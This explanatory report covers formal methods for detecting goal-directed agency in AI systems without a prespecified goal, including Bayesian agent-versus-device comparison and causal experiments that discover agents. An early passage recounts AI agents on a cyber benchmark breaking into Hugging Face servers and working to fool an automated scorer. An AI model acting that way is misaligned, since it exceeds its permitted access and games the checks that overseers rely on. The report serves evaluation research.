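# Using formal measures of goal-directedness to detect agency in AI systems when no goal is specified in advance

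## What does it mean to look for agency without naming a goal?

Agency is the capacity to act in pursuit of goals. Many worries about advanced AI concern systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, so developers and outside evaluators test AI models for signs of such goals. Since about 2018, a few groups of researchers have also tried to define goal-directedness mathematically, as the degree to which the pursuit of some goal explains what a system does. They hope to compute that degree from the system's behaviour or from experiments on it. The question here is whether these formal measures can find goal-directed behaviour when nobody has said in advance which goal to look for.

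Most existing tests start from a guess about what a model might pursue. For example, an evaluator who wants to know whether a model would try to copy itself to another computer builds a situation in which it could, and counts how often it does. Both the situation and the scoring rule are designed around copying, so if the model never tries, the evaluator learns something about self-copying under those conditions but very little about anything else the model might pursue.

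In this report, a scan is a search for agency in which the tester does not name the goal beforehand. Some searches fall between naming a goal and naming none. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) mentions a content recommender that someone suspects of trying to influence its users' preferences, without a clear idea of the direction. The tester knows roughly where to look, in the users' preferences, but not which change in them to look for.

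A case from July 2026 shows how a reasonable guess about an agent's goal can go wrong. OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cyber-attack skills, when many of them broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the agents as "hyperfocused on finding a solution" and took them to be after the test's answers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), based on the outside evaluation group's six days at OpenAI, gives a different motive. The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They seem to have broken in mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack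 surprised me* that she had been "very wrong about" this, among other things, because she too had expected a theft of answers. The finding is uncertain, since the investigators left much of the reading to AI tools that they call often unreliable. If it is right, a test for answer theft might well have flagged the break-in, but it would have misdescribed the agents' goal. It would also have missed their efforts to fool the scorer, which METR estimates made up most of the activity on the agents' shared message board in the day and a half before the attack.

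The opposite mistake, seeing a goal where there is none, is at least as easy to make. People readily see goals, and they have more freedom to do so when they start without a fixed hypothesis. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares recent research on AI "scheming" (the covert, strategic pursuit of misaligned goals) with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. It says the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to their subjects and relied too heavily on anecdote. Looking for agency by reading transcripts and judging whether anything seemed purposeful would have the same weakness. This is why a definition that yields a number, and can yield zero, is of interest.

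### A mouse, some cheese and the basic vocabulary

A toy example from MacDermott and colleagues illustrates the small vocabulary that the formal methods share. A mouse stands in the middle of a gridworld, an artificial world made of squares. A block of cheese lies to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse observes where the cheese is, then moves left or right.

The mouse's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, the mouse might move towards the cheese with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2, wherever the cheese is. Researchers represent a goal with a utility function, which scores outcomes. For the goal of getting cheese, the function gives +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. A policy is optimal for a utility function if no other policy has a higher expected score. The mouse in this example has an expected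 score of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, while a mouse that always moves towards the cheese has an expected score of 1, so the first mouse is fairly good at getting cheese but not optimal.

In a longer corridor the mouse has to choose several times, and the usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the world is in some state (here, the squares that the mouse and the cheese occupy). The next state depends only on the current state and the mouse's action. This restriction keeps the calculation manageable. A computer can start at the last step and work backwards, finding for each state the action that leads to the most utility.

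That calculation goes from a goal to a policy, whereas inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and infers a utility function that would account for it. MacDermott and colleagues note that inverse reinforcement learning is for finding which goal a system is optimising, while they want to know to what extent it is optimising one. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) make a similar point in *Agents and Devices*, where they say that a method for inferring a person's intentions from their actions does not show whether to treat a given system as an agent in the first place. Given the path of a falling leaf, such a program will return whichever utility function fits the leaf best, because it can only output utility functions.

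Comparing explanations requires their likelihoods. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it assigns to the observed data. Suppose the mouse makes ten runs and heads for the cheese in eight of them. The hypothesis that it heads for the cheese with probability 0.8 on each run assigns that particular sequence a probability of 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or about 0.0067. The hypothesis that it goes left or right at random assigns it 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098. The ratio is about 6.9, so the ten runs multiply the odds of cheese-seeking over chance by that amount.

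Factors like this multiply across runs, so it is easier to take their logarithms and add them. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat of evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.72. The ten runs supply 1.93 nats, or 0.19 per run. A mouse that never missed the cheese would supply 0.69 nats per run (the natural logarithm of 2), the most that a choice between two directions can provide against pure chance.

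This calculation is a little unfair, because the figure of 0.8 came from the same ten runs that it was then used to explain. A fairer hypothesis is that the mouse goes for the cheese with some fixed but unknown probability, with every value from 0 to 1 treated as equally likely in advance. The factor then drops from 6.9 to about 2.1. Accounting for the freedom to adjust the hypothesis afterwards therefore lowers the factor even when only one number is adjustable, and a scan leaves open an entire utility function.

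The last basic idea is the intervention, an experiment that sets a variable, or the rule governing it, from outside. Suppose the cheese was on the right in every run and the mouse always went right. "It wants the cheese" and "it always turns right" would then predict the same moves, and watching more runs like these would not show which was correct. The tester can put the cheese on the left, or she can change what the mouse's actions lead to, for example with a trick floor on which a step to the left carries the mouse to the right. A mouse that is after cheese should start stepping the other way once it has had a chance to learn about the floor, while a clockwork mouse will carry on as before.

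### The intentional stance

The claim that the mouse wants cheese still needs a justification, and two of the three formal methods explicitly use one from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) distinguishes three strategies for predicting the moves of a chess-playing computer. From the physical stance, one traces the state of the circuits forward using the laws of nature, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. From the design stance, one reads the program and assumes that each part does its job, but the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict this way. From the intentional stance, one treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. An opponent can still work out which move would be most rational, given the goals of chess and the information the machine has, and expect that move.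 People take this stance toward animals without noticing. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, everybody knows it will go to the cheese without consulting its physiology.

Dennett holds that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone who is trying to explain and predict its behavior. The same computer can be a rational opponent to the player and a faulty mechanism to the repairman. Whether it really has beliefs makes no difference to the prediction. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, quotes him as saying that practical success decides whether the intentional stance suits an object, whatever its inner life is like. This helps anyone who wants to measure goal-directedness, because predictive success can be measured in nats. It also comes in degrees, and for that reason *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay on what Dennett's view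 means for AI safety, recommends that people stop debating whether future systems will or won't "be agents".

Orseau and colleagues use three of Dennett's examples to illustrate possible results of the comparison. The first is a thrown stone. Newton's laws directly predict its parabolic path. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground would require a further explanation of why it takes that path rather than another, without making the prediction more accurate.

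A thermostat is a borderline case. It can be described as a device, by its mapping from inputs to outputs ("If the temperature is below the setting, start heating"), or by a goal ("Keep the temperature close to the setting"). The two descriptions are about equally simple and predict about equally well. Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests that a goal is useful for uniting varied behaviour. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many sensory cues, and a physiologist would probably find nothing common to all these episodes that other behaviour lacks. The goal of getting food is what unites them. A thermostat has only one cue and one response, so it has no such variety for a goal to unite.

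For the game-playing computer, by contrast, a goal is the better description. Orseau and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which can play Go at a high level even without searching ahead through possible moves. A mechanical description of the network would consist mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes one line. The example also shows that a system need not plan or deliberate for a goal to be the better description, since this network only reacts to the current board.

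These verdicts seem right, but they rest on a sense of which explanation is simpler, and Dennett himself describes a habit that can distort that sense. When a prediction from the intentional stance fails, people first revise what they thought the agent knew or how much they thought it cared about something, and only much later doubt that it is rational. If the mouse turns away from the cheese, they might suppose that it was not hungry or that it preferred the darker corner. With enough such revisions, any behaviour can be explained as rational.

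### Why "it maximises something" is empty

That last statement has a proof, and the proof takes two lines:

1. Take any policy, and define a utility function that gives 1 to each action the policy takes in each situation and 0 to every other action.
2. The policy scores 1 at every step, no policy can score more, and so the policy is optimal for this utility function.

(If the policy involves chance, give 1 to every action that it sometimes takes, and the argument goes through as before.)

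An even simpler way to make a policy optimal is to give every outcome the same score. But then every other policy is optimal too, so this is clearly not evidence of a goal. The function in the proof is more misleading. If the policy is deterministic, it is the only optimal policy for that function, so the fit looks perfect.

Suppose a mouse chooses its direction by tossing a coin. After ten runs, the tester writes down a utility function that rewards exactly the ten moves it made. The hypothesis that the mouse was maximising this function gives the record a probability of 1, compared with 0.5¹⁰ for chance. That is an advantage of 6.9 nats, or odds of about a thousand to one. For the mouse that really did go for the cheese eight times out of ten, the advantage over chance was less than a third as many nats. The stone is also optimal for a utility function that rewards each point of its own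 parabola. Because such a function can be written for the coin-tossing mouse, the hungry mouse and the stone alike, finding one rules nothing out. The function only restates the recorded behaviour, so it doesn't help predict the eleventh run.

MacDermott and colleagues say that any measure of goal-directedness must get around this result, and they describe a utility function tailored to a policy as overfitting that policy. This is a practical problem for language models, whose actions are the text they produce. If the set of utility functions over that text is rich enough, a model that always gives the same reply to the same prompt would get the highest possible score, whatever its replies are.

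If a tester writes down "the mouse wants the cheese" before the first run, the mouse's behaviour can prove her wrong. A scan that names no goal in advance lacks this protection against fitting a goal to whatever the system does, so it needs some other restriction. Orseau and colleagues compare descriptions of the system as an agent with descriptions of it as a device, so that a goal counts as evidence of agency only where it predicts better than a plain input-output rule. Zachary Kenton and colleagues test whether the system adapts its behaviour when the consequences of that behaviour change. MacDermott and colleagues require the utility function to be about something other than the system's own actions, such as where the mouse and the cheese end up.

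## Can observed behaviour alone tell an agent from a device?

Orseau and colleagues use Bayes' rule to choose between "agent" and "device". They consider a system that receives an input and produces an output at each step. From the record of its behaviour they compute two likelihoods, one for each description. Each description starts with a prior probability of one half. The priors then cancel, and the posterior probability (the probability after seeing the record) is

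P(agent | record) = L(agent) / (L(agent) + L(device))

where L(agent) and L(device) are the two likelihoods. Neither comes from a single hypothesis, because there are many possible devices and many possible goals. Each is a mixture, a weighted average over all the members of the class, and the observer has to choose the weights before seeing the record. This is how the method guards against fitting a goal to the behaviour afterwards. Suppose there are four possible goals with equal weights, and one of them predicts the record perfectly while the others fail completely. The mixture gives the record a probability of 1/4, so ignorance about the goal has cost ln 4, or 1.39 nats. With a million equally weighted goals the cost would be 13.8 nats, which a long record could still repay.

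### The two likelihoods

The experiments take place in a gridworld with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta) in fixed positions. The system is a yellow triangle that can move up, down, left or right.

A device in this world reacts only to the kind of cell in front of it and to its own last action. The cell can be a wall, an empty square or any of the four balloons, so there are 6 × 4 = 24 contexts, and a device amounts to a table with an entry for each. One such table makes the triangle follow the walls: it goes straight on until there is a wall in front of it, and then it turns. There are 4²⁴ tables with a definite action in every entry, or about 280 trillion. Orseau and colleagues also allow for devices that sometimes deviate from their table. For each context, they treat every possible set of probabilities for the four directions as equally likely in advance. If the triangle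 has been in a context n times, and has gone in the four directions n₁, n₂, n₃ and n₄ times, averaging over these sets gives the factor

3! × n₁! × n₂! × n₃! × n₄! / (n + 3)!

and L(device) is the product of these factors over all contexts.

On the first visit to a context, the formula assigns each direction a probability of 1/4. If the triangle goes right, the probability of "right" on the next visit to that context rises to 2/5, then to 3/6 and 4/7 if it keeps going right. Going right on all four visits therefore has a probability of 1/35, compared with 1/256 by chance. A device description predicts the triangle's moves well when the triangle is consistent within each context and meets few contexts, because the probabilities start again at 1/4 in each new one.

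For an agent, the calculation starts with a goal such as reaching the magenta balloon. The gridworld is a Markov decision process, so a computer can work out the best direction or directions from every square. Real agents make mistakes, and Orseau and colleagues model these with an "epsilon-greedy" policy. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes one of the best actions, and with probability ε it takes one of the others, choosing evenly within each group. They do not know ε, so they average over all values from 0 to 1. If B of the T steps in the record are best actions for the goal, the likelihood is the product of three factors:

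- 1/k for each best action, where k is the number of equally good directions at that point;
- 1/(4 − k) for each other action;
- 1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, B)] for the whole record, where C(T, B) is the number of ways to arrange B best actions among T steps.

The first factor gives each direction half the probability when two are equally good, because the goal does not determine which one to take. The second likewise divides the probability of a mistake equally among the wrong directions. The third corrects for not knowing the error rate. This same correction lowered the mouse's factor from 6.9 to 2.1 in the earlier example. L(agent) is the average of the results for the four balloons.

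If a triangle has a single best direction at each step and takes it 20 times in a row, its path has a likelihood of 1/21 under the right goal and so at least 1/84 under the mixture. That is a log loss of at most 4.4 nats, compared with 27.7 under pure chance. The factor 1/k also ensures that a utility function giving every outcome the same score predicts no better than chance, because each step then has a probability of 1/4.

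### Five runs among the balloons

The experimenters chose the triangle's moves, so the runs illustrate how the formulas treat different kinds of behaviour but do not test them on independently built agents. The table gives negative log-likelihoods in nats, so a lower number means a better prediction. The odds are calculated from the differences between these numbers.

| Behaviour of the triangle | Device | Agent | Odds |
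|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | about 290 million to 1 for device |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | about 940 to 1 for agent |
| Reaching the blue balloon by a slow route | 83.53 | 72.04 | about 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | about 110 billion to 1 for device |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | about 12 to 1 for device |

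For the straight run, the gap is 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85 nats. Since e^6.85 is about 940, an observer who starts from even odds ends up with odds of about 940 to 1 for "agent", a posterior probability of 0.999. An observer who initially thought that devices outnumber agents by a thousand to one would end up roughly undecided.

The low negative log-probability of circling under the device description is easy to reproduce approximately. In the tightest possible loop in open space, the triangle meets four contexts about six times each and always responds to a given context in the same way. Each context then contributes a factor of 1/84 to the probability, or 4.43 nats, for a total of 17.7. Choosing uniformly at random among four actions would give 34.7 nats over 25 steps, so the agent description, at 37.48, predicted the circling worse than chance.

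The slow route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough. If the triangle never bumped into a wall, 15 of its steps led away from the balloon. It is still classified as an agent by a comfortable margin. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the poor route. A triangle that simply reacted to the cell ahead would be unlikely to end up there.

The printed results for wall-following contain an error. With equal priors, the negative log posterior of the losing description should almost equal the gap between the two log-likelihoods, which is 25.46 nats, but the paper prints 17.24. For circling, it prints 19.40 against a gap of 19.47. With either number for wall-following, "device" is still overwhelmingly more probable. A more serious limitation is that all four goals are balloons. Orseau and colleagues remark that one may be tempted to say that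 the triangle "wants to avoid walls", but they did not include such a goal among the alternatives, so 45.55 measures only how badly wall-following is explained as a clumsy attempt to reach a balloon.

The random run is the one that should worry anyone who wants to use this as a detector. Describing it as chance would take at most 138.6 nats, fewer than either the device or the agent description. Yet the posterior for "device" is 0.92, because the formula allows only for devices and agents. A confident posterior can therefore mean only that one description is less bad than the other, so it would be sensible to report the comparison with chance as well. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, build a related measure with chance as its baseline. One version measures how much more likely a policy is to arise from drawing a reward function at random and then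 a near-optimal policy for it than from drawing a policy at random. This removes the need for a short list of balloons, but it also drops the simple reflex as a rival explanation, which is what exposed the wall-follower.

### An agent that changes its mind

In a further run, the triangle heads for one balloon (called magenta in one sentence of the paper and blue in another), turns round before reaching it and goes to the green one. No single goal explains this path well, because a good part of it goes the wrong way whichever balloon is taken as the goal. Encoding the path takes 92.14 nats with the agent mixture described above and 64.49 with the device mixture. These numbers give odds of about a trillion to one that the triangle is a device.

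Orseau and colleagues then modify the agent mixture to let goals change. They use a "switching prior", a data compression technique that averages over all possible sequences of goals. At step t the agent keeps its current goal with probability t/(t + 1) and otherwise draws a goal afresh. (The switching prior did not combine well with the average over all values of ε, so they used 50 evenly spaced values instead.) The length of the agent description falls from 92.14 to 30.30 nats, and the odds for the same moves are now about 700 trillion to one in favour of "agent".

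A change of goal at step 20 carries a penalty of about ln 21 + ln 4, or 4.4 nats. A step on which the goal singles out one direction can gain up to 1.39 nats over chance, so four well-directed steps can outweigh the penalty. This is fairly lenient, but a triangle that turned towards a different balloon every two or three steps would still gain nothing. If no switch is needed, the added penalty is at most ln(t + 1), which is small.

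From step 3 to step 19 of the run, the triangle seems not to be heading for the magenta balloon. This becomes clearer at step 10, when it enters a corridor, but the mixture cannot yet distinguish between the other three goals. After the turn, the mixture identifies the green balloon as the goal only once the triangle has passed the entrance of the middle corridor. This is useful for a scan because evidence that the triangle is pursuing some goal can build up before it is clear which one.

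The result is less encouraging for unfamiliar systems, because the experimenters knew they had scripted a change of goal and so knew which prior to try. Someone scanning an unfamiliar system would not know this. If she left out agents that switch goals, the posterior would strongly favour "device", with no sign that her class of agents was too narrow.

### Allowing every program

Orseau and colleagues also describe, but did not run, a universal version that replaces the hand-made classes with everything a computer could express. It uses a Solomonoff prior, which comes from Ray Solomonoff's 1960s theory of prediction. Every program for some reference computer counts as a device, and a program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs count for more. If a program ℓ bits long describes the system correctly, the mixture's total loss exceeds that program's by at most ℓ bits (0.69ℓ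 nats), however long the record. Utility functions can be weighted in the same way.

This generality limits how strongly behaviour can favour "agent" over "device". One of the programs is an interpreter for agents, which reads a utility function, works out the best action and outputs it. Anything that has a description as an agent therefore also has one as a device: the interpreter followed by the utility function. The device description is longer only by the length of the interpreter. If that is 200 bits, the odds for "agent" can never exceed 2²⁰⁰ to 1, however long the record of behaviour. But the length of the interpreter depends on the reference computer. On a machine with a built-in command for planning, it might be 5 bits, which would cap the odds at 32 to 1.

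A possible remedy is the speed prior, which also penalises programs for the time they take to run. Planning is slow, so this heavily penalises a device that imitates a planner. But the agent description isn't penalised for planning time, so if any device can also be written as an agent, then, as Orseau and colleagues note, "everything may look like an agent". They suggest penalising agents to compensate, for example by giving a utility function of length ℓ a weight of 2^(−2ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ). This reduces the weight of a 10-bit utility function by a further factor of about a thousand, and that of a 1,000-bit function that rewards precisely what the system did by a further factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. That makes it a reasonable way to discourage tailored goals, but the paper doesn't derive the factor of two, and the penalty is just as heavy for a system whose real goal is complicated.

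The difficulty is general. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove that a counterpart of the earlier result about tailored utility functions holds for combinations of goal and beliefs. They call it "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and a challenge for the 2018 Bayesian approach of Orseau and colleagues, who included Simon McGregor. The theorem does not rule out ranking the goals that fit, and the 2018 priors are an attempt to do this. McGregor and colleagues admit that their own framework provides no way to determine which attributions are better. The Bayesian approach therefore remains possible, but the theorem shows how heavily it depends on the prior.

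Another approach is to examine a system's internal dynamics instead of comparing how well the two descriptions predict. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) ask whether those dynamics are consistent with the system having beliefs about hidden facts, updating them and acting optimally on them. (A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which the agent cannot see the full state.) This requires a model of the system's internal states, which a record of behaviour does not supply.

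### Behaviour too simple to compress

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes the approach as a test of compression, because a hypothesis that predicts a record well also allows a shorter encoding of it. The paper raises two objections. The first is that the test works only if the behaviour is complex enough to compress. If a system makes a single choice between two options, its policy already has a very short description, and calling the system an agent cannot shorten it.

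This also follows from the formulas. In one example, a mouse always sees the same thing and can go left or right, and the cheese is always on the right. If the mouse goes right B times out of T, the device and agent likelihoods are both 1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, B)]. The posterior therefore stays at one half, whatever the mouse does and however many runs there are.

Suppose instead that the cheese appears on either side equally often and the mouse can see where it is. A device needs two entries in its table, one for each side, while the goal of getting the cheese covers both. If the mouse never misses, the odds favour "agent" by 3.3 to 1 after 10 runs and 26 to 1 after 100. The objection therefore holds for behaviour with no variety but is too strong for behaviour with a little, although the evidence accumulates slowly even when every run is faultless.

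The same arithmetic applies to a thermostat with two readings ("too cold" and "warm enough") and two responses. After 100 readings, half of each kind, the odds would again be 26 to 1 for "agent", even though the thermostat was supposed to be the borderline case. This happens because the observer stated the goal in advance but left the device's table to be learned from the record. If she had also written down the rule "heat if it is too cold", with an unknown error rate, the two likelihoods would have been equal. The odds measure how much the goal helps an observer with particular prior knowledge, so they change with that knowledge.

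### The rock in the pipe

Kenton and colleagues' second objection is that the 2018 method, which uses only a system's actual behaviour, might wrongly classify an object as an agent when its behaviour is optimal by accident. For example, a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe behaves optimally for reducing the flow of water.

The rock is a weak example. If we give it two options, staying and rolling away, and it always stays, there is one situation with two possible outputs, so the posterior remains at one half, as with the first mouse. The universal version would presumably favour "device", because "it stays where it is" is a much shorter program than a description of water, pipes and flow. Orseau and colleagues treat a thrown stone as a device for the same reason.

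Suppose the triangle is a toy train whose rails happen to lead to the magenta balloon by the shortest route. It makes the same moves as in the straight run, so the likelihoods are the same and the odds are again 940 to 1 for "agent". The devices in the experiment cannot represent rails, since they respond only to the cell in front and the last action. Giving them a table with a separate entry for every square would not help, because each square is a new context on a first journey, so the probability assigned to each move never rises above 1/4. To favour "device" after one run, the observer would have to know about the rails beforehand.

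Orseau and colleagues reply that the answer depends on the observer, and they propose that the prior could depend on her background knowledge and computing power. For someone who has seen one journey and knows nothing of the rails, "it is going to the magenta balloon" is the better summary. Someone who has seen the rails should give "it follows the rails" a high prior and reach the other conclusion. On this view, neither has made a mistake. Further observation could also lead them to agree, because the likelihood of the agent description would fall if the balloon moved and the train still went to the old place.

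The two groups also define "agent" differently. For Orseau and colleagues, AlphaGo's policy network strongly invites the intentional stance. Kenton and colleagues say that a policy that no longer learns is generally not an agent, because it would not adapt if its actions began to have different effects. The two definitions can give the same network opposite labels even if both groups agree on which moves it will play.

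Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that agency can only be judged relative to a frame of reference. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° can be said to have the goal of setting it to 20°. Dismissing this goal as meaningless requires a principle about which goals count, and the thermostat's behaviour does not provide one. Their argument is philosophical, and they have not yet given a formal proof. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the perspective rather than an objective feature of the system.

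In practice, two competent testers could scan the same record and get opposite results, as the goal-switching run shows. But the Bayesian method requires them to write down their assumptions, so they can find out why they disagree.

The relative view has more trouble with prediction in new conditions, a problem the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raises in a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance*. People usually argue that AI is risky because a system pursuing the wrong goal will do something new and harmful after deployment. Shah replies that if having a goal just means that the intentional stance reliably predicts the system, we still have to ask why it does. The stance predicts the toy train because of the rails, and a hungry mouse because of something about the mouse. A record of one journey to a balloon is compatible with both explanations, but they lead to different predictions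 if somebody moves the balloon.

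## Can experiments on causes reveal which parts of a system are agents?

Moving the balloon would soon show that the toy train is not an agent, and Kenton and colleagues (2022; journal version 2023) base their method on experiments of this kind. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent because it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock in the pipe is not an agent, since it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

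Causal experiments are attractive for scanning a system for agents because the tester does not have to say in advance which part makes decisions or what those decisions are for. She lists some variables, changes them and watches what else changes. The result depends on which variables she lists.

### Changing the rules of the mouse's world

A mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves as intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and the mouse must choose without seeing it. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0.

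Three variables describe a single run: the direction the mouse chooses, the position it ends up in, and whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues call these object-level variables. Each has a mechanism variable, which determines how it depends on its causes. For the position, this is the probability that the mouse moves in the direction it chose. For getting the cheese, it is the probability that the cheese is on the right. For the direction, it is the mouse's policy, its rule for making that one choice. A mechanised causal graph shows all six variables, with an arrow wherever one directly influences another.

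If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it heads left, its chance is 0.30. Other settings give other results:

| Chance of moving as intended | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese, heading right | Chance of cheese, heading left | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
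| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.42 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | either |

A mouse that wants cheese will therefore switch to heading left if the cheese is usually on the left. It will also switch if the ice makes it slip three times out of four, because aiming left is then the best way to end up on the right. Both changes alter the mouse's decision rule, so the tester draws an arrow to that rule from each of the other two mechanisms. A clockwork mouse that always heads right would respond to neither change, so its rule would have no incoming arrows.

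The tester has to push one of the probabilities past one half to see a response. If the chance of moving as intended falls only from 0.75 to 0.60, heading right is still best, so even a perfect cheese-seeker behaves the same way.

Arrows between mechanisms are unusual because causal models commonly assume that mechanisms are independent. For example, the physical law relating temperature to altitude is the same in a flat country as in a mountainous one. Kenton and colleagues point out that this assumption fails for agents, because an agent's decision rule depends on how its actions affect the things it cares about. A search for agents can therefore start with mechanisms that respond to other mechanisms.

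The mouse can only respond to a change that it has had a chance to discover. Kenton and colleagues imagine it going through the same world many times and learning only from earlier runs. To intervene on a mechanism, the tester changes it in every run, waits until the mouse's behaviour settles, and then estimates the decision rule from many further runs. If she instead pushes the mouse to the left in a single run after it has finished learning, she changes an object-level variable, and the mouse has no chance to adapt its policy.

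Many real cases would fall between these two. For example, a system might notice that the cheese had moved but not that the floor had changed. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the theory to agents that know about some interventions but not others.

### Does the mouse want the cheese or the right-hand square?

The mouse's rule responds to changes in both the ice and the cheese, but this mouse cares about its position only because of the cheese. To show this, the tester cuts the effects of a variable, here the mouse's position, and lets the mouse learn that she has done so. For example, she can toss a coin to decide whether the mouse gets cheese. The mouse then has a 0.5 chance of getting cheese whatever it does, and it stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that it valued its position only as a means of getting cheese. A mouse that liked the right-hand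 square for its warmth would keep adjusting to the ice.

Getting the cheese has no further effects in this model, so the tester has none to cut. But she also has to check that the mouse responds to the cheese because of what its own choice leads to. To do this, she carries the mouse to a random square whatever direction it chooses. A mouse that was adapting in order to get cheese now has no reason to respond to the cheese's location. If its rule still changed with that location, something other than the consequences of its choice would have to explain it.

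Kenton and colleagues call an arrow that passes both checks a terminal edge. An arrow from W's mechanism to V's mechanism is terminal if V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism when W no longer affects anything, but stops responding when V no longer affects anything. In the mouse's graph, the arrow from the cheese mechanism to the decision rule is terminal, and the arrow from the ice mechanism is not.

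### From experiments to a list of agents

Algorithm 1 produces the mechanised causal graph from the results of experiments:

1. Choose two variables, W and V, of either kind. Hold all the others fixed, set W to different values, and draw an arrow from W to V if the probabilities for V change. Do this for every ordered pair.
2. Check that each object-level variable has exactly one mechanism, and report an error if not.
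3. For each arrow between mechanisms, do both cutting experiments, and label the arrow terminal if it passes.

The mouse's six variables form 30 ordered pairs, and seven of these get arrows. The direction affects the position, which affects whether the mouse gets the cheese. Each of the three mechanisms affects its own variable. The last two arrows run from the ice mechanism and the cheese mechanism to the decision rule.

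Algorithm 2 labels the variables without further experiments. If a terminal edge runs from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V, the algorithm labels V a decision and W a utility. It labels all remaining variables as chance variables. It assigns decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal edges connect them, directly or through other variables. The mouse's graph has one terminal edge, so the algorithm identifies a single agent that chooses a direction to get the cheese, even though the tester didn't specify the decision or the goal.

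Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms together recover the true graph exactly if five assumptions hold:

1. Each agent has at least one decision and one utility, its decisions and utilities are linked by downstream effects, and no such link joins two agents.
2. Whatever changes the tester makes to the mechanisms, every agent knows about them and responds optimally in every situation.
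3. When several decision rules are equally good, an agent always chooses the same one, so it never switches without a reason.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges.
5. The tester can make any variable depend on its causes through any deterministic function she likes.

A short proof shows that the algorithms find every decision. Suppose an agent chooses 0 or 1, and one of its utilities lies downstream. The tester sets the mechanisms in between to copy the choice, so the utility is 1 if the agent chooses 1, which an optimal agent does. When she inverts the last mechanism, the agent switches to 0. When she cuts the choice off from its effects, all choices are equally good and, by Assumption 3, the agent stops responding. This pattern defines a terminal edge.

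The guarantee against false positives is less impressive, because it relies directly on Assumption 4, that only a decision ever produces this pattern. Without the five assumptions, Kenton and colleagues claim only that the algorithms will find a decision if the graph includes something the agent is trying to influence, if this matters enough to shape its behaviour, and if the tester can make changes that alter the best policy and that the agent can respond to. The algorithms may also report decisions that do not exist.

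Assumption 3 could easily fail in practice. Suppose the tester is carrying the mouse to random squares, and the mouse happens to switch direction when she moves the cheese, even though it has nothing to gain either way. Algorithm 1 then removes the terminal label, so Algorithm 2 misses the mouse. If the mouse also switches for no gain while the tester is handing out cheese by coin toss, it may appear to value its position for its own sake. A neural network that the tester retrains from new random starting weights could plausibly switch in either case.

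### Recommenders, actors and critics

Kenton and colleagues apply the algorithms to several examples. In each one, they write down the true structure of the system, work out how ideal agents would respond to the experiments, and derive the resulting graph. They do not experiment on any trained system, so the examples test whether the definition gives sensible answers when someone already knows how the system works.

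In the simplest example, X causes Y, Y causes Z, and no mechanism responds to any other. There are no terminal edges, so the algorithms report no agents. This shows that they can return a negative result, which a useful detection method must be able to do.

Content recommenders may push people towards extreme views, because this makes their clicks easier to predict. In 2021, Tom Everitt and others proposed preventing this by rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks. In their graph, a change in the user's opinion did not affect the predicted clicks, so they concluded that the recommender would have no incentive to cause one.

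Kenton and colleagues, who include Everitt, found that this conclusion depends on where the user model comes from. If the company fits the model to data on past users, a change in how people react to recommended content would change the data, then the click predictions, and then the best policy for the recommender. This chain runs between mechanisms, so it does not appear in the 2021 graph. Kenton and colleagues say that the recommender influences people in a goal-directed way because it adapts to how its choices influence them. The chain may be absent if the designers obtain the predictions another way.

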